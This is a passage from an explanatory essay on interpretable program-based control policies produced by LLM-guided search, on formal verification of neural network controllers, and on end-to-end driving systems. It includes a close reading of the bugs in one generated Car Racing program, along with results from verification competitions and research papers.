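A designer who follows this method has to write a sketch and train a network before the search can start. Searching for programs also takes many trials. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best earlier methods needed tens of millions of interactions between programs and their environment. Liu, Yu and colleagues reduced that number by letting a language model, which has already learned a great deal about programming, guide the search.

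In *Discovering Interpretable Programmatic Policies via Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search*, which first appeared in August 2025, Hu and colleagues had a language model write whole policies in Python. Their method, MLES, needs no network to imitate and no fixed grammar. It keeps a pool of 16 programs and stores each program's code with a short statement of the idea behind it, its score, and a picture of what happened when it ran. The picture might be a map of a car's path or overlaid frames of a landing craft.

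In each round, the system selects parents from the pool, favouring those with high scores, and sends them to the language model with one of four instructions:

- write a program that uses a fundamentally different strategy
- find what the parents have in common and build a new program on it
- study the picture, work out what went wrong and revise the logic
- study the picture and adjust the most important numbers

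The system runs the new program in the simulator, stores its score and picture, and adds it to the pool. In the main experiments, Hu and colleagues repeated this until they had sent 2,000 queries to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model even then. The queries for Car Racing cost about 42 US cents.

The model receives pictures because a score alone doesn't show how to improve a program. A car that covers 60 percent of the track may have braked too late at one bend or stopped for no reason, and these faults need different repairs. To measure the benefit, Hu and colleagues took five pools of programs for Lunar Lander, a task in which a policy must land a small craft on a pad, and applied the third instruction for two rounds. The best program's score rose by 1.2 percent when the model received no evidence of behaviour, by 3.6 percent when it received the craft's coordinates as text, and by 4.4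 percent when it received a picture. Most of the benefit therefore came from showing the model what had happened, whether in text or in a picture. Hu and colleagues list the need to design a suitable picture for each new task as a limitation.

They compared MLES with PPO and with EoH, an earlier search method that uses a language model but no pictures. For Lunar Lander, the score combines reward, fuel use and the share of successful landings, and a value above 1 means the craft landed safely every time. For Car Racing, 100 means the car completed every track. The figures are averages over five runs.

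| Method | Lunar Lander, training | Lunar Lander, test | Car Racing, training | Car Racing, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.629 | 0.653 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| EoH | 1.053 | 0.776 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| MLES | 1.090 | 0.819 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| PPO | 1.032 | 0.846 | 99.2 | 94.5 |

On the test cases, PPO scored slightly higher on Lunar Lander and MLES slightly higher on Car Racing. Neither lead means much, because each task had only ten test cases and Hu and colleagues report the variation between runs only for training. The programs and the networks were about equally good on these two tasks, which is a better result for code than the slower laps of 2018. MLES was also faster, reaching a Car Racing score of 95 in a little over three hours, while PPO took 12 hours on the same computer. This is mostly because MLES can evaluate eight programs at once, as the two methods needed about the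 same number of simulated drives.

The researchers gave the search a starting program for each task. The best Lunar Lander program keeps the structure of its starting program, but most of the numbers are different and it adds a term for the square of the vertical speed. Without starting programs, GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.667 on Lunar Lander, though it still scored 92.0 on Car Racing. A newer model, GPT-5-mini, scored 1.013 on Lunar Lander and a perfect 100 on Car Racing under the same conditions. Dependence on human-written code therefore seems to be a weakness of the older model more than of the method.

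Hu and colleagues also tried to improve the results on unfamiliar cases by running all 16 programs in the final pool together. In Lunar Lander, the programs voted on the action, and the test score rose from 0.819 to 0.901. In Car Racing, the system averaged their outputs, and the score rose from 96.4 to 97.9. The researchers present this as an advantage of having a pool. But the combined controller is harder to read, and readability was the reason for using code. Anyone who wants to know why the controller turned left has to trace 16 programs and work out how their outputs combine.

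### Reading the Car Racing program

Hu and colleagues print their best Car Racing program in full. It is a good test of how much a reader can learn from code because it is short and handles both perception and decision-making.

The program first converts the picture to hue, saturation and brightness with OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library. It then builds three masks. A mask is a second picture that is white wherever the original has a colour in a chosen range and black everywhere else. A course assignment from the University of Washington warns students that a mask can also highlight areas of the image they don't care about. The Car Racing program uses these ranges:

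| Mask | Hue | Saturation | Brightness | Used by a later line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track | 0–179 | 0–255 | 60–200 | Yes |
| Off-track | 40–90 | 100–255 | 100–255 | No |
| Kerbs | 180–255 | 100–255 | 100–255 | No |

Next, the program cuts a window 48 pixels wide and 32 high from the middle of the track mask. If the window contains no track pixels, the program brakes fully. Otherwise it computes the average column of the track pixels, m, and sets the steering to (m − 24)/24, so the car steers right when m is to the right of the middle. The remaining lines set the throttle and brake from the steering and the speed.

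The Car Racing program's kerb mask can never match a pixel, because it requires a hue of at least 180 and OpenCV's hues run from 0 to 179. OpenCV halves the usual 360-degree hue scale so that each value fits into one byte. The hue slider in *Session 5*, part of a course on finding a race track with OpenCV, accordingly ends at 179. The red of the simulator's kerbs has a hue of 0.

No driving test could have revealed this fault, because no later line uses the kerb mask. But if an engineer trusted the comment beside the faulty line, "Curbs detection", and added a rule to slow down whenever the mask shows a kerb, the rule would look sensible but never take effect.

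The track mask has a more serious problem. It accepts every hue and saturation, so it counts any pixel that is neither very dark nor very bright as track. The road is grey, with a brightness a little over 100. The mask's upper limit is 200, and the darker of the simulator's two grass colours has a brightness of 204, so the program avoids treating most of the grass as road by only 4 levels out of 255. If the grass were 2 percent darker, track pixels would fill most of the window regardless of where the road went. Their average column would be near the middle, so the steering would stay close to zero and the car would drive almost straight on at the first bend. The check for missing track would not trigger, because the mask would still find many track pixels.

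The starting program did not have this weakness. It required the red, green and blue values of a track pixel each to lie between 95 and 115, and the grass's green value is almost 90 levels outside that range. During the search, the language model replaced this test with a much looser one, and the score still rose from 18 to nearly 100. Every training and test track used the same colours, so keeping the wider margin would not have raised the score.

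Lowering the upper limit for saturation in the track mask from 255 to 50 would exclude the grass in any light, because grey has almost no saturation and the grass has a saturation of about 127. The program already describes the grass correctly in its off-track mask, but no later line uses that mask. Advocates of code can fairly count this as a success, because a reader can see the fault, explain it and fix it by changing one number. Finding the equivalent weakness in the PPO network would take a test with darker grass, and correcting it would take more training.

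Some faults in the program concern the decision rather than perception. When a moving car's steering value rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the throttle jumps from 0.05 to about 0.5, so the car gets more throttle in a sharp bend than in a gentle one. According to its comment, the line responsible reduces the throttle during significant turns, but it does so only when the car is almost stationary. In the task description, Hu and colleagues had specifically warned the language model against accelerating while turning sharply.

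The brake has a similar defect. In sharp bends the program always sets it to 0.1, whether the car is just above the threshold speed or at top speed. The formula takes the smaller of 0.4 and the current value plus 0.1, which would let the braking build up from one step to the next, but the reset that keeps the throttle low on straights also applies to the brake.

If the car leaves the road and stops where the window shows no track, it will stay there. With the brake fully on, the picture doesn't change, so the program keeps producing the same output. The lines at the end that are meant to prevent stalling can add throttle but never release the brake.

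The program can also steer wrongly when the window shows two stretches of road. Suppose the road ahead is straight and fills columns 14 to 33, so the average column is 23.5 and the steering is almost zero. If another part of the circuit, beyond a hairpin, fills columns 40 to 47, the average moves to 29.2 and the steering to 0.22, so the car turns right on a straight road. This danger was also in the task description, but no line of the program deals with it.

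The program scored as well as the network despite these mistakes. The score measures how much of the track the car covers, and a car can cover nearly all of it even if the program sets the wrong throttle in bends and never detects a kerb. Readable code can score highly and still contain a fair number of mistakes, and its readability helps only if someone reads it.

That reader also has to study the code rather than the descriptions that come with it. Hu and colleagues describe the program as adjusting its steering sensitivity to the car's speed and previous actions, but in the code the steering depends only on the average column of the track pixels. The 20 graduate students who said they could understand the code valued its comments, but several of the comments are wrong and may have made the program seem clearer than it is. Nobody asked the students to look for faults, so we don't know how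 many they would have found.

The same caution applies to the history of the search. Hu and colleagues describe MLES's search for a policy as entirely transparent because the system stores every ancestor of a program together with the language model's stated reasons for each change. *REFLEX*, a later system of the same kind, divides the work that MLES gives to a single model call between one model that examines the evidence and writes a diagnosis and another that changes the code. The stated reason is that a combined call obscures why the model chose a particular change. Separating the tasks may lead to smaller improvements, however. When Hu and colleagues had one model describe the picture and another revise the Lunar Lander programs from the description, the best score rose by 3.0 percent instead of 4.4 percent.

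### Putting a network in front of the program

Colour ranges are enough to find the road in a game where it is always the same grey, but they would not find one in rain, at night or under fallen leaves. For more complex scenes, Hu and colleagues suggest their hybrid of a perception network and a program, in which "the critical decision logic remains fully transparent and verifiable". They consider this necessary for applications such as autonomous driving.

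The Car Racing program shows how perception could be separated from decision logic. The decision logic uses whether there is any track in the window, the average column of the track pixels, the speed and the previous action. A network trained to recognise roads could supply the first two, and would probably cope with darker grass far better than the brightness limit does. The lines that set the throttle and brake would stay the same, including their faults, which a reader could still find.

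However, Hu and colleagues did not test the suggestion, which appears in an outlook in the paper's appendix. None of the policies they tested took its input from a neural network. The programs received eight named numbers directly from the simulator in Lunar Lander, and four in an additional task, balancing a pole on a cart. In Car Racing, the perception consisted of the colour masks, which are as readable as the rest of the program.

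They also do not prove any property of any policy. The paper describes the programs as verifiable, and its code repository, *MLES* by QingL2000, advertises "verifiable control policies". The repository's tool for checking a finished policy is a test mode, which runs the policy on new tracks and picks out the worst 10 percent of cases. This testing is a sensible way to look for failures, but it is not a proof. In this literature, "verifiable" usually means that someone could attempt a proof.

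The Car Racing program's brake output can only be 0, 0.1 or 1, which a careful reader can establish in a few minutes and an SMT solver could confirm. If an engineer specified that the car must brake harder in a sharp bend at higher speeds, the solver would return a counterexample, two different speeds at which the brake is 0.1. Both results would hold for every value of the average column, including values that a perception network had got wrong.

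## The case for keeping the network and verifying it

Researchers who want to keep the network argue that nobody needs to read it, because a tool can prove that it meets a specification even if no person can say what its units represent. When an SMT solver checks a program, it uses the program's arithmetic and ignores the comments and variable names that help a human reader. A trained network is also arithmetic, and because its weights no longer change, it is a fixed mathematical function. Keeping the network also avoids the loss of performance that can come with replacing it, as it did with Verma and colleagues' slower racing programs.

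The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks used to advise aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers that describe the encounter, passes them through 300 hidden units and scores five possible advisories. When researchers first tried to prove ten properties of these networks, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The same checks are now part of an annual competition for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that each tool gets 116 seconds per check.

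This approach has a weakness that faster tools will not remove, because a proof covers only the specification someone thought to write. A proof of obstacle avoidance could have succeeded for the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. Someone reading the Car Racing program can notice, without suspecting it beforehand, that it never uses its kerb mask, but a network has no such text to read.

### Bounding the output of a network

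Like those of the Car Racing network, the hidden units of a typical network replace negative sums with zero. Engineers call this function ReLU. Suppose a tiny network computes a brake command u from a single input x:

> u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2

The specification requires u to stay between 0 and 1. The simplest way to check this is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with the range it could lie in. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The difference u therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the specification.

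The true range of u is 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic overestimates it by treating the two terms as independent. For u to be −1, the first term would have to be 0, which requires x = 0, and the second would have to be 1, which requires x = 2.

A verifier can recover the exact range by splitting the problem at x = 1, where the sign of x − 1 changes, and writing each unit's output as an expression in x:

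> for x from 0 to 1: u = x − 0 = x, which lies between 0 and 1
>
> for x from 1 to 2: u = x − (x − 1) = 1

Keeping the expressions matters as much as splitting. In the second case, interval arithmetic would subtract a number between 0 and 1 from one between 1 and 2, giving a range of 0 to 2.

One split was enough here. In a larger network, every unit whose input can be positive or negative may need its own split, and each split can double the number of cases. With 300 such units, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

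Verifiers are therefore designed to prove as much as possible before splitting. For x from 0 to 2, ReLU(x − 1) lies between the straight lines x − 1 and x/2. So u is at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is at least 0, and at most x − (x − 1) = 1. These bounds prove the specification without splitting. The choice of lines matters, because the line 0 is also a valid lower bound for ReLU(x − 1) but would prove only that u is at most 2.

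This technique is called linear relaxation. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds. It then splits the undecided cases into parts and drops each part once the bounds settle it.

Nobody has found a method that verifies every network quickly, and there is a theoretical reason to doubt that one exists. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every network would therefore give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many famous ones in logic and scheduling. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, still cite this result to explain why very large networks remain out of reach.

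One of the competition's benchmarks encodes random logic puzzles with up to 100 variables as neural networks. Each puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when that clause is false and 0 when it is true. If a network has one such unit per clause, and further units rule out inputs between 0 and 1, the puzzle has a solution exactly when some allowed input makes every clause's unit output 0. The benchmark uses a similar encoding.

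The result is about the hardest cases, so it doesn't show that any particular controller is hard to verify. It also applies to code, since a program with hundreds of interacting conditions can encode the same problems. A short program is easier to verify largely because it has few cases.

### What current verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition ranked 13 tools, up from seven in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). It used 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. Vibecheck came second, and its developers built it in two months by having an AI coding tool write it. The organisers also introduced a format in which a specification can compare two runs of the same network, as needed for the steel mill's requirement that a thicker slab should get a larger reduction.

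The networks in the competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but a network's size is a poor guide to how much a proof covers. The largest is an image classifier, and some of its specifications allow only a single pixel to change. In another benchmark, a network must keep recognising an indoor object while the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

Verifying a network against small changes to a whole picture already takes a lot of computation. Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers to be verifiable, then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per picture to prove that no small change to the pixels could lead to a wrong answer. The table shows four of the six networks. A change of 2/255 is less than 1 percent of the full brightness range.

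| Network and pictures | Largest change per pixel | Classified correctly | Proved correct under every such change | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Standard width, TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

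With changes of up to 2/255, the wide network classifies more pictures correctly than the standard one, but the verifier proves fewer of its answers, probably because it runs out of time more than twice as often. Training for larger changes also lowers accuracy a lot. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 32 by 32 pixels, a ninth as many as a frame of Car Racing.

A verifier is software and can itself be wrong. The competition organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a proof is harder. They therefore deduct 150 points for a wrong answer, award 10 for a right one, and include problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when a search over sampled inputs finds no violation, a method its developer describes as unsound. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the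 computer running the network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues tightened their rules on this in 2026 but say that borderline cases remain. Anyone relying on a claim that a network is "verified" should therefore find out which tool was used.

### Following the closed loop

Each ACAS Xu check covers a single decision. To prove that a car never hits an obstacle, a verifier has to follow the closed loop from a whole set of starting states at once.

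Suppose the obstacle is 24 to 25 metres away and the car is travelling at 19 to 20 metres per second. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds, and full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second squared. The verifier first bounds the network's output over all of these states, as in the ReLU example. If the brake command lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the state after one step lies within these ranges:

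> distance: from 24 − 2.0 = 22.0 to 25 − 1.9 = 23.1 metres
>
> speed: from 19 − 0.56 = 18.44 to 20 − 0.40 = 19.60 metres per second

The next step starts from these ranges. If the distance stays above zero at every step until the car has stopped, no starting state in the original set leads to a collision.

The distance range has widened from 1 to 1.1 metres, and the speed range from 1 to 1.16 metres per second. Some of this widening is unavoidable, but some comes from combinations that can't occur, such as the strongest braking in a state where the network would brake gently. Over dozens of steps, this excess width can grow until the ranges include a collision that no real drive would produce. Verifiers limit it by dividing the starting set into smaller cells, or by keeping expressions across several steps instead of reducing each step to plain ranges.

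This method suits controllers with a few named inputs, because a few ranges can then describe everything the controller might receive. Sasaki and colleagues report on four tools and 12 benchmarks of this kind. In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's acceleration. Its inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and the verifier must show that for the next five seconds the distance between the cars never falls below 10 metres plus the distance the controlled car travels in 1.4 seconds. The controlled car starts 79 to 100 metres behind the other one, at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. A single proof may cover only a narrow range of speeds like this one, so a manufacturer would need many proofs.

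A proof that a controller is safe for five seconds does not cover the sixth. To prove safety for a drive of any length, researchers can look for a set of safe states that the machine never leaves once inside. The verifier then needs to check only one step, but from every state in the set. One benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' competition uses networks to define such sets for control tasks with two to six state variables.

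For a controller with five named inputs, an engineer can prove properties of the whole closed loop without rewriting the network as code. Rewriting it might still make the proof easier to produce or the controller easier to repair.

### Training a network to be easier to verify

Researchers can train networks that are easier to verify instead of waiting for better verifiers. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) do this in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* for policies whose inputs contain errors, such as a distance that may be wrong by up to 10 centimetres.

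Standard reinforcement learning computes the policy's action for one observation at a time. Earlier attempts to make policies robust added errors chosen by a particular attack method to the observations. Wendl and colleagues found that those policies improved only against the attack used in training. Their method passes the entire set of possible observations through the network and penalises the size of the resulting set of actions. If a 10 centimetre error can move the brake command anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, training pushes the network towards a narrower range. A closed-loop verifier also needs narrow ranges, because they slow the growth of the set of states from step to step.

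The resulting policies could be verified for input errors up to nine times as large as with standard reinforcement learning. If a standard policy passed with errors of up to 10 centimetres, one of these policies would pass with up to 90 centimetres at best. Training still has to balance robustness against accuracy, because the penalty alone would favour a policy that ignores its inputs and always brakes at 0.3, since its range of actions is the smallest possible.

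### There is no equation for the camera

Step-by-step verification needs a formula for every part of the loop. With a camera in the loop, the verifier still starts from ranges of distance and speed, but the network takes pixels as input. No formula gives the picture a camera will take 24 metres from an obstacle, because the picture also depends on the obstacle's shape and paint, the light and the weather.

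Researchers fill this gap with an image generator, a second network trained to produce the picture for a given state. The generator and the controller are joined into one large network that takes a few named quantities and returns an action, so the verifier can treat it like any other network. The generator also removes the need to define an obstacle in pixels, because the braking rule can refer to every picture the generator produces for a distance shorter than the stopping distance.

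In 2022, Sydney Katz and colleagues used this approach for an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera on its wing. Their generator was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Besides the state, the GAN takes a few random numbers that vary the images. The verifier has to cover all values of these numbers, although nobody can say what weather or lighting a particular value represents.

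In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the random numbers, so their generator draws exactly one greyscale picture of 96 by 96 pixels for each state. In training, they gave more weight to the parts of the picture that affect the controller's action, which they found by covering one patch at a time. They also penalised the generator whenever the controller acted differently on the drawn picture than on the original.

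They tested it on controllers that map pictures directly to actions in four simulated tasks. Three are standard control exercises: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill and swinging a pendulum. In the fourth, a car brakes behind a stopped vehicle in the driving simulator CARLA. Each proof covers 20 steps, or two seconds for the braking car. For every set of starting states, the verifier computes the lowest and highest margins by which the car or pole could meet its specification. The gap between them was 1.9 to 69 times narrower with the new generator than with a GAN.

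The researchers then have to decide how to divide the starting states into cells. If a cell contains both safe and unsafe states, no bound can prove the whole cell safe or unsafe, so they cut it where 1,000 quick simulations suggest the boundary lies. If the bounds on a cell are too loose, they test each state variable by halving the cell along it, simulating one run from the middle of each half and comparing the controller's actions. They then cut along the variable that changes the actions most. In the pole task, this is often the cart's speed, which one picture doesn't show but which affects all the later pictures.

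The table gives the share of starting states still undecided after 400 seconds of computing, or 800 seconds for the last two tasks. A decided state may have been proved safe or unsafe.

| Task | Interval arithmetic, even splitting | Linear relaxation, even splitting | Linear relaxation, action-guided splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 27.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 22.7% | 4.3% |
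| Pole on a cart | 100% | 27.5% | 8.2% |
| Braking car | 89.1% | 87.2% | 55.6% |

Interval arithmetic decided nothing in two of the tasks, for the same reason it failed on the brake command u. In the braking task, the closest to a real application, more than half of the states remained undecided even with the best method. This was so even though the car starts only 6 to 8 metres from the obstacle, at 6 to 6.4 metres per second, and the controller has about 37,000 parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the Car Racing network.

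Generating only one image per state makes verification easier but leaves out the variation that makes real camera images difficult to handle, so a proof about a car on a clear afternoon doesn't cover dusk. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) restores variation in a form that people can interpret. Its image generator takes the state and a few physical quantities, such as the lighting, each with a stated range. The verifier covers every combination within those ranges and lets the conditions change at every step.

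Their main test is an emergency braking system, also in CARLA. The car starts up to 60 metres from a stationary obstacle at up to 30 metres per second, and acts 20 times a second for about 12 seconds. The researchers divide the starting states into 10,000 cells and try to prove for each cell that the car stops in time. They first simulate many runs from each cell and mark the cell as failed if any run breaks the specification. For the remaining cells, they push the set of states forwards, as in the braking example, splitting where necessary. If that isn't enough, they also work backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to one. They verified 6,536 cells with grey pictures, 3,774 of them by working backwards.

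| Generator and verifier | Proved safe | Failed | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey pictures, best earlier verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey pictures, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New generator, colour pictures, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The large number of failed cells is weak evidence against the controller. Under the benchmark's braking figures, a car at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop, and no controller could avoid a collision from roughly 32 percent of the starting states. About 35 percent of the cells failed, and a cell counts as failed even if only one of its states does. So the network brakes in time almost wherever stopping is possible, at least in the generator's pictures.

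Verification takes a lot of computation for such a small problem. The grey pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels, and 1,043 GPU-hours is about six weeks on one Nvidia H100 processor. Akinwande and colleagues still had nearly all of the undecided colour cells to analyse, and they estimate that finishing would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

This braking system uses two networks instead of a single end-to-end one. The first estimates the distance from the picture, and the second turns that estimate and the true speed into a brake command. The researchers changed only the first network and compared how many cells they could verify in about ten GPU-hours. They could verify 120 with a small convolutional network and 10 with the much larger network that came with the benchmark, although the larger one estimated distances more than twice as accurately. The colour results in the table use the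 small one. Writing the brake decision as code would not remove the computation needed to analyse the first network, because the verifier would still have to account for how the system processes the picture.

### Proofs about drawn pictures

All of these proofs hold for the loop that contains the generator. If a real camera takes a picture that the generator can't produce for that state, the proof doesn't cover what the controller does next. Both groups acknowledge this and rely on measurements to show that the generator is close enough.

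Geng and colleagues ran each controller with the generator's pictures and with the original ones, then compared the resulting paths. On average, the paths differed by less than 1 percent of each variable's range in the three control exercises and by 4.45 percent for the braking car, hardly better than the 5.26 percent they measured with a GAN. They suggest that future work could put a statistical bound on this difference. When they put too much weight on rewarding the generator for producing the right action, the pictures became up to 11 times less accurate while the actions hardly improved, because the generator was fitting the controller instead of the camera.

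Akinwande and colleagues train their generator on the pictures alone, without adjusting it to the controller. On unseen colour pictures, it scored 0.82 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, while the earlier GAN scored 0.49. However, an average over sample pictures can't rule out a bad match in a state where it matters. The original pictures in the braking tests also came from a simulator, and the researchers name training on real camera data as a next step.

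Failures are easier to confirm than proofs. If the verifier finds a starting state from which the car crashes, an engineer can try that state in the simulator or on a test track, and Akinwande and colleagues cite evidence that failures found with learned generators carry over to real systems. A proof of safety can't be confirmed this way, and it covers only the pictures the generator can produce, which may not include a child half hidden by a parked car. Verifying a wider range of pictures takes more computation. Engineers can instead leave pictures out of the proof and assume a limit on the error in the estimated distance, but that limit has to be justified.

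## The case for end-to-end learning with testing and a safety checker

The verifiers in the previous section had difficulty with a braking controller that takes 32-by-32-pixel grey images as input. Tesla's driving network receives video from eight five-megapixel cameras, so a proof covering every input it might receive is not feasible for now. People who build such networks accept this. They argue that splitting the network into readable parts would make it drive worse, and that they can establish its safety by testing the whole system and checking its actions with separate software.

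### What an interface leaves out

The Car Racing program is a small example of how a hand-chosen interface can lose information. The only information its steering rule receives about the road is the average column of the track pixels. A straight road that fills columns 14 to 33 has an average of 23.5. A fork whose branches fill columns 4 to 13 and 34 to 43, with grass between them, has the same average. The program steers almost straight in both cases, so at the fork it drives onto the grass. Rewriting the steering rule can't help, because the rule receives the same number for both scenes.

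An end-to-end network receives all the raw data, so it could tell the two scenes apart. More generally, the best possible policy that uses the raw data x is at least as good as the best one that uses only an interface's output φ(x), because the network could in principle compute φ(x) itself and act on it in the same way. But training may not find the best policy. For example, the CoinRun agents could see the coin and still learned to ignore it.

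On real roads, it is hard to know in advance which quantities the interface should contain. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov says that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (2021) likewise calls it extremely difficult to determine whether a description of the scene is enough for every decision. In the talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, showed a car waiting for chickens to cross the road. To judge whether a bird is about to cross, the car has to notice how the bird's legs are moving, and few engineers would think to include a variable for that.

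Another of Elluswamy's examples is a puddle in the car's lane. The car can drive through it or go round it in the oncoming lane. The better choice depends on the size of the puddle, whether another car is coming, and whether the road is visible far enough ahead to tell. Tesla once used separate modules, which were easier to debug, but its engineers found it very hard to write such judgements as rules.

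The puddle example is a better argument against short rules than against interfaces, because all three considerations can be named, and a small network that takes them as inputs could learn from human drivers how to weigh them. The chicken example is harder to answer, because an engineer would have to know that legs matter before adding them to the interface.

Separate parts can also pass on their errors. If detection, tracking, prediction and planning were each right 99 percent of the time, and any mistake spoiled the result, the whole system would be right only 0.99⁴ ≈ 96 percent of the time. Real systems are less fragile, because a later part can smooth over a brief error, but it needs information about how reliable its input is. Suppose a lorry in fog could be either 24 or 36 metres away. An interface that passes on only one distance might report 30, which is wrong in both cases. Elluswamy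 complains that modular systems have "leaky abstractions" because they can't pass on all the uncertainty in the raw measurements. Engineers could add a measure of uncertainty, or several possible distances with their probabilities, but every addition makes the decision logic longer and harder to read.

### Training perception for the sake of the action

When engineers train perception separately, they have to choose how to score its output. If they penalise the squared error in distance, an error of 2 metres counts as much at 100 metres as at 10, although only the error at 10 metres is likely to affect braking. In joint training, the penalty applies to the car's action. The training algorithm computes how a small change to each weight, including those in the layers that process the picture, would alter that penalty. In a post quoted by Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the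 future of self-driving*, Elluswamy describes this as gradients that flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Perception therefore improves mainly where an improvement changes what the car does.

Two papers from 2016 supported this idea with experiments. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues trained a network to turn camera images into motor torques for a robot doing tasks such as hanging up a coat hanger and screwing a cap onto a bottle. The jointly trained network succeeded more often than one whose vision layers had learned only to locate objects. A version that passed on only the estimated positions did worst.

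In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at Nvidia trained a network to steer a car from camera images, using about 72 hours of human driving. The network learned to respond to the edges of the road although nobody had labelled them. They argued that people choose intermediate goals such as lane detection partly because these are easy to interpret, which doesn't make them the best goals for driving. The network controlled only the steering, and a person handled lane changes and turns.

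Engineers can build a system from separate parts with named outputs, keep the interface between them, and still train all the parts together to improve the system's actions. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, also quoted in Understanding AI, points out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, not how they structure it.

But joint training can make names such as "distance" misleading. Suppose the decision logic brakes slightly too late. Training could correct this by making perception report every obstacle as 3 metres closer than it is. The car would then brake at the right moment, but the log would give a distance of 22 metres for an obstacle 25 metres away. To prevent this, engineers have to keep a separate penalty for errors in the reported distance, which partly restores the hand-chosen goal that joint training was supposed to replace.

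A network can also supply information to a conventional controller without replacing it. *VIGOR-MPC* (Trisovic, Rickenbach and colleagues, 2026) does this with model predictive control. At each step, such a controller computes the best sequence of actions for the next few moments, subject to constraints such as the edges of the track, but carries out only the first action. The network uses noisy, incomplete information from perception to adjust what the controller optimises. It learned this by imitating a slower controller that looked further ahead and had perfect information.

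On unfamiliar race tracks, the resulting controller came close to the slower controller's lap times with less than a tenth of the computation per step. Trisovic and colleagues criticise end-to-end policies for having no way to handle constraints, which their own controller states explicitly. Their result doesn't refute Elluswamy, because racing doesn't test situations like his example with the chickens. It shows that engineers can keep some of the benefit of learning while still using a controller whose constraints people can read.

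### How four companies build their driving systems

Of the four companies that follow, Tesla comes closest to using a single network. It describes its method as "end-to-end pixels-to-actuation". The network takes in video, navigation instructions, the car's speed and steering, and sound, and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. The Chinese outlet 天天值得买 (2026) reported on Elluswamy's June 2026 talk in *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解*. According to its account, the network runs 36 times a second and has no hand-written rules or fixed division into stages.

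According to the talk, the network takes in about two billion tokens, the small pieces into which software cuts its data, and outputs only two numbers. Elluswamy concedes that a network can learn all sorts of false correlations from so much data. To counter this, Tesla searches its fleet's driving for rare and difficult examples to train on.

Tesla's network can also produce readable outputs, including a three-dimensional model of the surroundings, the positions of vehicles and pedestrians, and reasons in words. Engineers use these outputs to investigate failures. But Elluswamy says the engineers can detach them while the car is driving, and then the car's actions can't depend on them. As in Zakershahrak's grid world, a correct description would not guarantee a sensible action.

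Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, also describes its system as one end-to-end network. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that combining a network with a rule-based system often combines the weaknesses of both, or just adds cost and complexity. Kendall also thinks it is naive to expect a complex intelligent machine to be interpretable enough to trace an outcome to a line of code. As evidence that the approach works, Kendall cites a car that took journalists around Tokyo four months after Wayve first drove there.

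But Kendall also says that more data alone won't eliminate a network's errors and that the architecture has to be "safe by design". Wayve's diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system", though Understanding AI could find no details of how it works.

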